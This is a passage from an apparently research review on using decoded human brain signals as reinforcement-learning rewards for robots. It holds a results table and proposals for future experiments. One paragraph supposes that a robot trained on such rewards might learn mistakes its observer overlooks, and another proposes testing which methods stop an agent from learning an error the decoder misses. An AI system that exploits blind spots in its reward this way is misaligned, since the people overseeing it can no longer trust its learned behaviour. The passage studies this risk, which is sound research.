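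| *Hybrid brain-computer interface* | Only reward, assumed perfect | No | Chance | Above chance for most people in the public recordings |
| Xu and colleagues, feedback before training | Auxiliary reward | No, to generated attempts | Maze reward alone | 2.25 times faster |
| *Accelerated Robot Learning* | Guide for exploration | Yes, before the final stage | Task reward alone | Reached the goal more reliably |
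| Kim, Shin and Lee | Auxiliary reward | No, replayed | Sparse reward, 0.00 success | 0.39 success |
| *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* | Auxiliary reward | No, replayed | Sparse reward, 0.22 success | 0.14 to 0.37, depending on the weight |

None of these experiments used live brain responses as a reward throughout a robot's training on a long, continuous task. Such a test would show whether the robot learns to make mistakes that its observer overlooks, and whether the decoder still works after the observer has been watching for hours. The robot would also have to learn much faster, since nobody could watch the 150,000 steps that Kim, Shin and Lee's simulated arm took in a single run.

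None of these experiments varied the decoder's error rate while a person was giving live feedback. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* includes simulations with different levels of accuracy, and similar tests are planned for the snake game. An experimenter with a good live decoder could randomly flip some of its labels before they reached the robot. This would measure learning at different values of J with the same people, task and robot, instead of comparing individuals who differ in many other ways.

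The methods for limiting harm also need a direct comparison. An experimenter could use the same recorded responses to test a small fixed weight, a decaying weight, potential-based shaping and guidance without a decoded reward. To include systematic errors, they could make the decoder overlook one particular mistake and see which method prevented the agent from learning it.

It is also uncertain whether a robot can learn from brain signals how a person prefers a task to be done. The robot arm experiment came closest, because only the volunteer knew the target, but the arm had to learn only where to go. A stronger test would ask two groups to prefer different routes to the same goal, keep the task reward identical, and check whether the groups' robots learned different routes.
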